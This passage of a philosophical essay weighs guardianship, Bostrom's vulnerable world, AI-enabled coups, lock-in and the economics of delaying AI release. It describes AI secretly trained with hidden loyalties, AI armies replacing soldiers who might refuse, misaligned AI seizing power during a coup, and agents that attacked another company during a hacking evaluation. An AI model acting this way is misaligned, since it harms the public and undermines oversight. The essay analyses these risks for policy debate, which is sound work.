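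The other part is the selection effect that Bostrom and Tegmark noticed in the safety argument for the RHIC collider. Suppose the yearly risk of human extinction since 1945 has been either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving eighty years would be about 45 per cent at the higher risk and about 92 per cent at the lower. An observer on another planet who initially thought the two risks equally likely could reasonably raise the odds on the lower one to about two to one after seeing humanity still alive. But historians on Earth would find that humanity had survived whichever risk was the true one, so they cannot treat its survival as an ordinary successful test.

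Some people dispute this conclusion. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though she could not have observed the other outcome. If that reasoning is right, survival is some evidence of low risk. In the example above, though, it would only double the odds that the risk was low. It still would not show whether open or closed societies were responsible, because a final error by either would have left no historians in either.

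The closer a mistake would come to killing everyone, the stronger the selection effect and the weaker the evidence from its absence in history. A nuclear exchange between two countries would probably have left plenty of people to write about it, so its absence is some evidence, though not much. Bostrom thought an all-out war between the superpowers might have been worse, with effects lasting long enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

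A long safe history can also mislead people about new technology. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) considers the argument that if some simple process could destroy the world, it would have happened by now and nobody would be here. He replies that this works only for things likely to happen by chance. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a minute fraction of the arrangements have occurred in billions of years. A scientist who understood water could go straight to a dangerous arrangement, if one existed.

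Nielsen imagines a planet with carbon dioxide air and magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin protective layer. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, and nothing in their history would warn them of the danger. Once they knew enough chemistry to make oxygen and an intense spark, they could ignite the sand, and the fire would take more oxygen from the air and spread across the planet. An open society might make this discovery sooner because its chemists shared their results, but it might also be the only society in which someone publicly asked what the spark would do.

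Better evidence would have to come from decisions made before any harm occurred. Researchers could count the dangerous projects that scientists or officials proposed under each kind of regime, how many were stopped, and whose objections stopped them. The count would include the 1974 moratorium on combining DNA and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers could then estimate the share of errors that each regime stops in advance, which decides the comparison between A and B. They would still have to judge which abandoned projects were dangerous, since nobody would have tried them, and closed regimes rarely publish lists of projects they rejected.

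## Guardians, permanent rule and the loss of the power to correct

The historical record doesn't show which kind of regime stops more irreversible mistakes. Someone who fears such a mistake may therefore not trust free criticism and elections to prevent it, and may want a few well-informed people to have the power to forbid dangerous projects. This is guardianship, which means rule by a small group that is considered better qualified than the public and that the public can't remove. Popper objected that if the guardians turn out to be bad, the people are stuck with them. A defender of guardianship can answer that extinction is permanent, whereas a country can outlive bad rulers, as China outlived Mao.

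The stakes can make almost any sacrifice look small. In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Huemer (2020) supposes that humanity lasts a million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years. That makes 100 trillion lives, so a one in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Yet he says most people would laugh at anyone who worried about a risk that small. A government that depends on their votes will find it hard to spend much on preventing it, but one that doesn't could spend whatever it liked.

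### What Jonas and Dahl conceded

Some readers think Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, accepted this conclusion. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that technology had given people the power to make the Earth unfit for human life. He thought people may gamble with some of their own interests, but never with the existence of humanity. When forecasts disagree and the stakes are that high, he argued, people should act on the gloomier one.

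Jonas then asked which political system could impose the sacrifices this would require. He granted that autocracy has an advantage as a technique of government, because it can carry out unpopular measures without first winning consent. But he added that the tyranny would have to be well-intentioned, well-informed and right about what to do. He left open how a society could produce such rulers, and he doubted that the Communist states of his time would use their power in this way. A follower of Popper can accept that autocracy has this advantage, because Popper asked what happens when rulers are not well-intentioned or right.

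Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, took guardianship more seriously than most democrats do. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he observed that Americans had in effect already adopted it for nuclear strategy. A few officials and advisers made the decisions, and hardly any citizens knew enough to judge them. A defender of this arrangement could argue that citizens should leave such decisions to experts, as airline passengers leave the landing to the pilot.

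Dahl replied that technical knowledge doesn't qualify anyone to rule. How much risk of war to accept for the sake of an ally is partly a moral question, and generals and physicists have no special moral competence. Guardians would need moral understanding as well as technical knowledge, and they would have to put the public's good before their own. Few people have all three qualities, and someone would have to identify those who do. An AI researcher may be the best person to estimate that a project has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, but that doesn't make her the best person to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

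Dahl thought democracies had to help citizens become much better informed, because otherwise guardianship would continue by default. He did not claim that the public was already competent to judge nuclear strategy.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn when no ball can be put back. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make such devastation extremely likely, unless they first change how the world is governed. At present no police force can reliably stop every individual, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

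He distinguishes several ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to use a weapon | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Strong global governance |
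| Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | A climate far more sensitive to emissions than the real one | Ordinary law enforcement and global governance |
| Responsible people cause a disaster by accident | A bomb test that ignites the atmosphere | More caution, if everyone who follows is cautious too |

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them too weak for the worst cases. For instance, halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk in the first row by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how powerful a future weapon will be, so the number of attackers needed might be one, ten, a hundred and so on. Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers amounts to about 0.3 of a step, so it makes a difference in about 5 per cent of cases if the uncertainty spans six steps, and in about 10 per cent if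 it spans three.

Other measures have more obvious limits. Keeping a recipe secret fails if someone else discovers it, and threats of punishment don't deter people willing to die. This leaves two general remedies.

One is preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. As an example, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send recordings to AI software, which alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious, and the officer can send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

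The other remedy is global governance strong enough to stop states from fighting or racing with such technologies. In some cases it would also have to require every state to monitor its citizens. If a single misuse of some biological invention could kill billions, he writes, a state that protected privacy by refusing surveillance would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

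Bostrom doubts there would be time to build any of this after a black ball had appeared. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades and agreed only to limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

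Bostrom says that his hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for all this, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He offers no judgment on the overall balance, though critics often describe him as recommending these measures. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that people who know they are being recorded may stop saying anything unusual. A world government would be a single point of failure, since a bad one might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance system would be difficult to dismantle, and he concedes that a system on standby would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism". His immediate suggestions are much milder, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and background checks for people who work in certain laboratories.

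These reservations matter more because Bostrom counts as devastation any disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, a threshold well below extinction. Deaths on that scale would be worse than both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but humanity could probably recover from them. A world government created to prevent such a disaster might last much longer than the damage would have.

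### Guardians make mistakes too

Even honest guardians with excellent equipment would make many mistakes. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the monitoring software correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of plotters and 99.9 per cent of everyone else. It would miss eight of the 8,000 plotters, and if one person could destroy the whole world, any of those eight could do it. It would also accuse about 8 million innocent people. Officers could clear most of them, but they would sometimes release a real plotter too.

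The guardians might also choose the wrong policy, and the people who best understand a danger may not be in charge. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb favoured proposals for international control of nuclear energy, but by then they had little power over the decision.

Governments created many of the dangers that guardians would be expected to prevent. They built the nuclear arsenals, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. A world government would have its own reasons to want dangerous technology. Bostrom suggests that it could keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to acquire some, and his panopticon relies on AI to watch everyone and call in the police. If the danger is misaligned AI, connecting an AI system to every camera and police station on Earth could increase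 it.

Secrecy would make the guardians' errors harder to find. A government that bans a line of research because its details are dangerous can't fully explain the ban, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevents a disaster or protects a favoured company. Scientists who suspect the guardians are wrong may have to break the law to check.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that these objections change his example, which supposes a weapon so cheap and destructive that vaccines and other defences come too late. It's hard to see what except surveillance would work then. This is true, but it shows only that surveillance would be necessary in that case, not that such a weapon is likely or that a government with the power to prevent its use would reliably do so.

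Nielsen calls Bostrom's solution extreme, but he thinks people should ask whether they could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged that most existing systems are badly designed, because that leaves obvious improvements to try. These systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives.

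Nielsen also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet companies like Apple seem to have done surprisingly little harm. But he adds that Apple has no power of life and death over him. It also has competitors, and courts can punish it. A world government with the same information would have no competitors, and it might control the courts.

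He is less hopeful about who becomes a guardian. He observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading AI companies, which is a reason to doubt that a grave danger will bring careful leaders forward.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, ask who has the right to make such decisions for everyone. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that their field has relied on an unusual view of what makes the future valuable, held by a small and fairly uniform group of people. They want far more people to help judge which risks are acceptable.

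Huemer's calculation shows how much can depend on such a view. It gives people who might live in a million years the same weight as people alive now. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the expected deaths from a one in a million risk would be 8,000 instead of 100 million. That might justify an expensive safety programme but hardly a tyranny. Cremer and Kemp's question applies equally to AI developers. A company that goes ahead with a project despite a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is also choosing for everyone, without the excuse of trying to prevent something worse.

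### Rule that nobody can end

If the public could remove the guardians later, their mistakes might be tolerable. But guardianship by definition rules this out, so appointing guardians may itself be an irreversible mistake. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that is nearly impossible to change. The earlier comparison of an open and a closed regime counted only the closed regime's actions as possible irreversible mistakes, not the regime itself.

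So far, every totalitarian regime that looked permanent has ended, changed greatly or existed for less than a century. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought such regimes down. The economist Bryan Caplan, in an extract from his work published on Econlib (2005), asks whether their short lives were inherent or accidental. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years only because it lost a war. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to live relatively normal lives again. If later tyrants could learn to avoid these endings, Caplan argues, totalitarianism would be among the most important catastrophic risks.

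Caplan thought succession was the key to making a regime last. While free countries exist, anyone in line to succeed the leader can see how people live elsewhere and may lose faith in the system. A world government would remove this comparison. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least that long. He admitted that this involved guesswork, but warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one.

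### Replacing the people who might refuse

AI could let rulers do without the people whose refusal to cooperate has ended past regimes. To arrest, tax and watch millions of people, a ruler needs soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom may refuse. Bostrom notes that the plotters of the August 1991 coup attempt at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. But members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

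The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that someone will stop it. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, any one of whom could stop it by refusing or warning the authorities, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI systems replace most of the officers and the coup needs only five people, that chance rises to 77 per cent. The unilateralist's curse works in reverse here and protects the public, but replacing people with AI weakens that protection.

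Replacing soldiers with AI would probably matter most. An AI-controlled drone ordered to fire on a crowd will do so unless its developers have trained the system to refuse. Ten thousand drones running the same model share the same training, so they will probably all obey or all refuse, and whoever controls the training may control the army.

Officials can also bring down a regime by going on strike, but a ministry run by AI would keep collecting taxes. The government might have automated the ministry years earlier to save money, with no thought of a coup.

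Informers have always been limited in number and in what they could hear. In 1989 the Stasi employed about 90,000 people and used well over 150,000 informers to watch some 16 million East Germans. AI could listen to everyone at once, and it would never warn a friend, as a human informer might.

Even the ruler's death might not end such rule. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution could use AI to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. An institution run by AGI could record its goals in great detail and give them to new AI systems, which wouldn't grow old or gradually change their minds as human successors do.

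Storing the goals accurately is the easy part. Suppose each computer that holds a copy has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting a particular binary digit each year. If nine computers hold copies and restore the majority version every year, the digit changes only when at least five go wrong in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 80 million. Engineers call this technique error correction, and the regime would be using it to prevent the correction of political mistakes that Popper described.

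Finnveden and his colleagues claim that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely. The AI systems would have to pursue the regime's goals reliably, which requires a very good solution to the alignment problem. The regime would also have to be too strong for any rival to defeat. Even so, their argument gives some reason to doubt that the fall of earlier regimes shows a future one would fall too.

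### Coups in democracies

A 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power, including in an established democracy. Developers might make AI systems loyal to a particular leader instead of to the law. Someone might secretly train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, so that a government or army deployed it without knowing. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that was extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The report recommends training AI systems to obey the law, having auditors look for hidden loyalties, and ensuring that no small group has sole access to the most powerful systems.

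Alignment in the narrow sense doesn't prevent any of this. The better developers become at making an AI system obey, the more it matters whom it obeys. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter agrees that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment was working, because the AI would have handed power back to the person who gave the orders. But the commenter argues that an attempted coup would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to check on it. If this is right, accepting a greater risk of a human takeover doesn't by itself reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

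Some coups would not need an AI army. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that competitors' models and eventually open models will match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that fewer people will then be needed to disrupt a country's politics. A small group could attack important digital systems at a critical moment without first having overwhelming force. It seems plausible that such a group could cause disruption, but keeping power afterwards is much harder, and if any amateur could use the same methods, others might soon try to overthrow the group.

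### Deutsch's question and Popper's paradox

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch, a physicist strongly influenced by Popper, imagines a dialogue in which Socrates wonders whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes is the only moral imperative, and whether all other moral truths follow from it. Both extinction and permanent tyranny would violate this duty.

Deutsch asks whether preserving the means of correcting mistakes is the whole of morality, which is hard to believe. A country could keep fair elections, a free press and excellent universities while torturing its prisoners. It might eventually recognise its cruelty and stop, but the torture would be wrong in the meantime, even if it damaged no one's ability to correct mistakes. Preserving that ability is much more plausible as one important duty among others.

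The duty counts against autocracy, but it also binds democratic governments. Suppose a party wins a fair election and gradually replaces the army, police and civil service with AI systems trained to obey the prime minister. It bans no newspapers and cancels no elections. Four years later it loses, the prime minister refuses to leave, and nobody can remove him. The country lost its power to correct the mistake when the last independent officers left their jobs, perhaps long before the vote. By Deutsch's standard, this government did the same wrong as a general who seizes power in a coup. A company that recklessly risks human extinction also violates the duty, as does a government that knowingly lets it do so.

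Guardians could take away people's power to correct mistakes even if they ruled gently. Deutsch argues that people survive unforeseen dangers by creating new knowledge, so a regime that froze research to keep people safe could leave everyone helpless against the next danger.

The example of the elected prime minister is a version of an old puzzle. Plato saw that a free people might choose a tyrant, and Popper called this the paradox of democracy. If the majority ought to rule, and it votes for someone who will end majority rule, a democrat seems obliged to both accept and oppose the result. Popper avoided the contradiction by denying that democracy rests on the majority's right to rule. He valued elections as a protection against tyranny, so a democrat who normally accepts their results needn't accept one that destroys that protection.

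This explains why citizens are justified in resisting a tyrant they elected, but it doesn't give them the power to do so. In Popper's time they had some of that power because the tyrant needed soldiers and clerks. If he no longer needed them, the citizens would be just as justified in resisting but far less likely to succeed. They would therefore need safeguards in place before the government automated its army, such as requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders and letting people who don't answer to the prime minister test whether it does.

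### When the two dangers conflict

Control that is strong enough to prevent an AI catastrophe may also be strong enough to become permanent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible AI catastrophe this century, and strict controls would cut it to 2 per cent. Suppose the controls also have a 1 per cent chance in each decade of turning into a tyranny that nobody can remove. Over a century, that chance adds up to nearly 10 per cent. The risk of one disaster or the other would then be about 11 per cent, slightly higher than the 10 per cent risk without controls.

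If the controls were needed for only twenty years, the chance of tyranny would be about 2 per cent and the total risk about 4 per cent. Temporary control is therefore much easier to justify, provided the danger is temporary and the controls end. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and for centuries they gave up their power. In 44 BC Julius Caesar, who had an army loyal to him, became dictator for life. An expiry date works only if the people or machines that enforce the ruler's orders will also enforce that date.

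Dividing control among several people can also help. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it can't operate without permission from several independent parties. As an invented example, suppose the keyholders decide independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to abuse the system and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to use it in an emergency.

| Who must agree | Chance of abuse | Chance of failing to act |
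|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 5% |
| All three keyholders | 0.1% | 14% |
| Any two of three keyholders | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring all three keyholders to agree almost eliminates abuse but makes the system much less reliable in an emergency. Letting any two decide is better than having a single keyholder on both counts. This advantage would disappear if all three belonged to the same party or took advice from the same AI model.

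The number of people the controls have to cover also matters. Training the most capable AI models still takes enormous data centres, so for now a regulator can inspect a few companies without watching the whole population. A regulator who can only refuse permission for a training run also has much less scope for tyranny than one who commands the police. But if developers publish the weights of models that could help anyone cause mass destruction, a government trying to prevent their misuse would have to watch far more people, and Bostrom's freedom tags would begin to look like a serious proposal.

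Someone who fears tyranny may therefore have good reason to support narrow controls early. Bostrom similarly says that a well-intentioned project begun in a calm period could reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a more dangerous one from beginning in a crisis. But narrow controls may grow. A government could use its power over data centres to favour one company and then rely on that company's models to run its army, which would create the exclusive access that the Forethought report warns against.

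A useful test for any proposed control is Popper's question about bad rulers. If the controllers proved incompetent or corrupt, could other people remove them, using only the powers the controls had left them? A licensing agency answerable to courts and a legislature can pass this test, but a world government with universal surveillance and an AI army almost certainly can't. If no control that passed the test could prevent a particular catastrophe, people would have to compare the probabilities of the catastrophe and of permanent bad rule, because both would be irreversible and irreversibility alone couldn't decide between them.

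## Whether waiting is worth its price

Many controls on AI impose only a delay. A regulator might refuse to license a system this year, let researchers study it, and decide again next year. That takes much less power than a guardian would need. Delay also seems well suited to preventing irreversible mistakes, because people can still go ahead after waiting but can't undo such a mistake. But if the system is safe, waiting means that some patients will die of illnesses it could have helped to cure, and any other danger it might have reduced will last longer.

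### The value of learning first

Economists worked out the basic argument for delay while studying land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a wild area that nobody can restore afterwards, if people will later learn more about its value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris through public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because averages leave out the chance to change plans after learning more.

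Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open in order to learn before deciding. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) defines it as how much more waiting is worth when one will learn something than when one won't.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system will be obsolete in two years. It yields a benefit of 10 a year if it is safe, but releasing it causes a loss of 1,000 if it is unsafe. With a 2 per cent chance that it is unsafe, releasing it now has an expected value of 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −0.4, so a developer who had to choose today should abandon it.

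The developer could instead wait a year for a test that catches 80 per cent of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one. Waiting gives up a year's benefit but cuts the chance of releasing an unsafe system from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so waiting is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.004 × 1,000, or 5.8. If the developer waited a year and learned nothing, releasing the system then would be worth −10.2, so the developer would never release it and the wait would be worth 0. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with the test and without it, 5.8.

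| Chance that the system is unsafe | Release now | Wait and test | Wait and learn nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 | 7.9 | 0 | Release now |
| 2% | −0.4 | 5.8 | 0 | Wait and test |
| 5% | −31 | 0 | 0 | Don't release |

At 1 per cent the quasi-option value is even larger, at 7.9, yet the developer should release the system now. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper to correct another economist, A. M. Freeman, who had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative because he confused the value of learning with the overall advantage of waiting. Free information can't make a decision worse, but the losses from waiting a year for it may exceed its value. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces an act's benefits, which people then weigh against its costs as usual. They did not claim that people should refuse every irreversible act.

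In this example, waiting is the better choice once the risk passes about 1.2 per cent, but only because the test is fairly good. At a 2 per cent risk, a test that caught half of unsafe systems would not justify the wait, and the developer should abandon the release. At 5 per cent, even a system that passed the test that catches 80 per cent would still be too dangerous to release.

A loss of 1,000 is also far too small to represent human extinction. If the loss were a million, the developer could release a system that passed the test only if the risk before testing had been below about 1 in 20,000. For the worst outcomes, the length of the delay matters less than whether any test could be good enough.

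People seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for Henry's result. Their subjects took less irreversible positions when they expected to learn more before their next choice.

### When learning is a reason to act now

Economists later found that the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that it does when a choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible. It also does in his example of a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways. The more she will learn before her next decision, the less she should pave now. But his results are ambiguous for someone deciding how much to save. If she will soon learn what her investments will earn, she has a reason to save more, so that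 she can take advantage of the news, and a reason to spend more now, because better-informed choices will leave her better off later anyway.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this to substances that build up over time, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They compared two economies that face the same risk, in one of which scientists will learn more about the damage. People in that economy can make deep cuts later if the news is bad and avoid pointless ones if it is good, so they have a reason to put off sacrifices. But putting them off also exposes them to more risk in the future. In the model, expecting to learn justifies earlier prevention only if

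prudence > 2 × risk aversion

Risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes uncertainty, and prudence measures how much more she saves when her future income becomes less certain. For a utility function *v*, they are −*v*″/*v*′ and −*v*‴/*v*″. In one common family of functions, *v*′(*x*) = *x*^−γ, so they equal γ/*x* and (γ + 1)/*x*. The condition then holds only if γ is less than 1. Someone whose γ is 1 is indifferent to a bet with an even chance of doubling or halving her wealth. So only people less risk-averse than that would cut pollution sooner because they expect to learn more, which is nearly the opposite of what the word "precaution" suggests.

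This matters for AI because irreversible mistakes can happen in two different ways. Releasing a system that might take over is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing choice, where the prospect of learning more is clearly a reason to wait. The slow transfer of jobs and decisions to AI is more like the build-up of a pollutant. The theory gives no general answer to whether a society that expects to understand this process better in ten years should slow it now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but confirms that it can fail.

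### Rules for the worst case

All these calculations depend on a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for an AI catastrophe. Even one researcher's estimate can change several-fold, as David Dalrymple's did. In the example above, a change from 2 per cent to 1 per cent reverses the decision.

People can apply precautionary rules without such a number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States, calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts cautious versions like the first but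 objects that strong ones would forbid everything, because regulation and inaction also create risks.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has proposed narrower principles for the worst dangers. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he says that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to stay flexible while information comes in. For a developer who waited for the test at a 1 per cent risk, the premium would be 1.9, the difference between 9.8 and 7.9.

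The strictest rule is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 whether the system is released now or tested first, because the test might miss the danger. So maximin forbids the release either way, and would still do so if the test missed only one unsafe system in a billion. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though he thinks it attractive in certain circumstances, such as when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. In that situation, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may well favor the same choice.

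Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, set out stricter conditions for using maximin in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowing most of them from John Rawls. He argued that maximin is reasonable if people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. He added that the threatened outcomes must be realistic, which stops people from invoking the rule against every disaster they can imagine.

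Some AI risks probably satisfy most of these conditions, but the condition about gains is much harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may care little about what AI could add to her life, while someone with a fatal illness might care about it more than anything else. The cautious option must also guarantee a tolerable outcome. If a ban on AI left people exposed to an engineered plague, or gave one government permanent control of every data centre, its worst case would be unacceptable too, and maximin could no longer justify it.

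Philosophers disagree about whether any single principle captures good precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than a single principle does. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) discusses Martin Peterson's argument that the precautionary principle, once made precise, is incoherent as a decision rule.

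*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a more promising basis, giving worse outcomes extra weight even when people know the probabilities. A developer who counted a 1 per cent chance of disaster as though it were 2 per cent would choose the test over releasing the system now. Unlike maximin, this approach still lets her go ahead when a risk is tiny, and it gives her a reason to improve the test. She would have to defend the extra weight to people who don't share her caution, but the source of their disagreement would at least be clear.

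### Safety from trials

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people find out what is dangerous largely by trying things. Requiring proof that a trial is safe before allowing it would therefore also prevent the discoveries that make people safer. He gave the example of jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall. He thought foresight worked when people knew fairly well what was coming, and that otherwise they should rely on being able to recover.

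Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for delay changes if people can learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But biologists can study the medical uses of a forest's plants without clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental questions are more like this. When acting is the only way to learn, they say, the important question is how much action is needed.

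Developers learn about AI both before and after releasing it. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings before anyone outside the company uses it. To learn how criminals or lonely teenagers will use it, the company may have to let some of them use it.

A limited release can be better than a year of laboratory tests. Suppose it yields 1 in its first year if the system is safe, reveals 90 per cent of unsafe systems, and causes a loss of only 50 if the system is unsafe. At a 2 per cent risk, the limited release followed by a full one is worth about 7.8, compared with 5.8 for waiting and testing. But suppose a single copy of an unsafe system could cause the whole loss of 1,000. The limited release would then be worth about −9.2, much worse than never releasing the system.

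Wildavsky is right about trials whose worst outcome is small, as it was for most trials in the history of technology. With AI, it is hard to know beforehand how bad the worst outcome could be. The people who ran the hacking evaluation in July 2026 presumably thought it could do little harm, until their agents attacked another company.

### Dangers that delay leaves in place

Deutsch is a sharp critic of precautionary rules, even though his duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes seems to favour caution. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism". He thinks it is far too optimistic to stay put and expect existing knowledge to protect people, because past civilisations fell for lack of knowledge that would have saved them. He would have people learn faster instead.

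Pausing the use of a technology can do serious harm. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan closed its nuclear power stations and replaced them with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that this caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident itself did.

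Deutsch's objection grows stronger the longer the delay lasts, so it counts much less against a year of testing than against an indefinite ban. Suppose each year carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of some other catastrophe that safe AI would prevent. In the earlier example, waiting a year cuts the chance of an AI disaster by 1.6 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of other danger. If both disasters would be equally bad, the wait would have to last about sixteen years for the added danger to cancel the gain.

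It also assumes that new knowledge helps the defence in time. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. There may be no defence against some of them. If someone found an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, he writes, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. He finds that example implausible, but he thinks self-replicating machines might be a realistic one.

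Nielsen adds that the order of discoveries can matter. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and missiles are less dangerous to a country that built an effective shield first. This suggests that Deutsch could accept delaying one dangerous technology while people develop defences against it faster, since that would speed up the growth of some knowledge and slow only a small part of the rest.

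The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most effort into defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They favour building resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures such as better computer security. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations because they say this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

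Resilience can substitute for delay. If better defences cut the loss in the example from 1,000 to 500, releasing the system now at a 2 per cent risk would be worth 9.6 and waiting for the test would be worth 7.8, so the developer should release it now. Defences also protect people against rulers and criminals who would ignore a pause, and they don't require anyone to estimate the probability of extinction correctly.

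But resilience needs survivors who can still act, so it can't help with a failure that leaves none. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that they see no good reason to expect such a failure soon. Their strongest evidence is that adoption is slow, but slow adoption gives little protection against accidents that happen before anyone adopts a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking a test, not working for a customer. People who are unsure how quickly AI will become dangerous have good reason to want both stronger defences and the power to pause.

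### Postponing a fall

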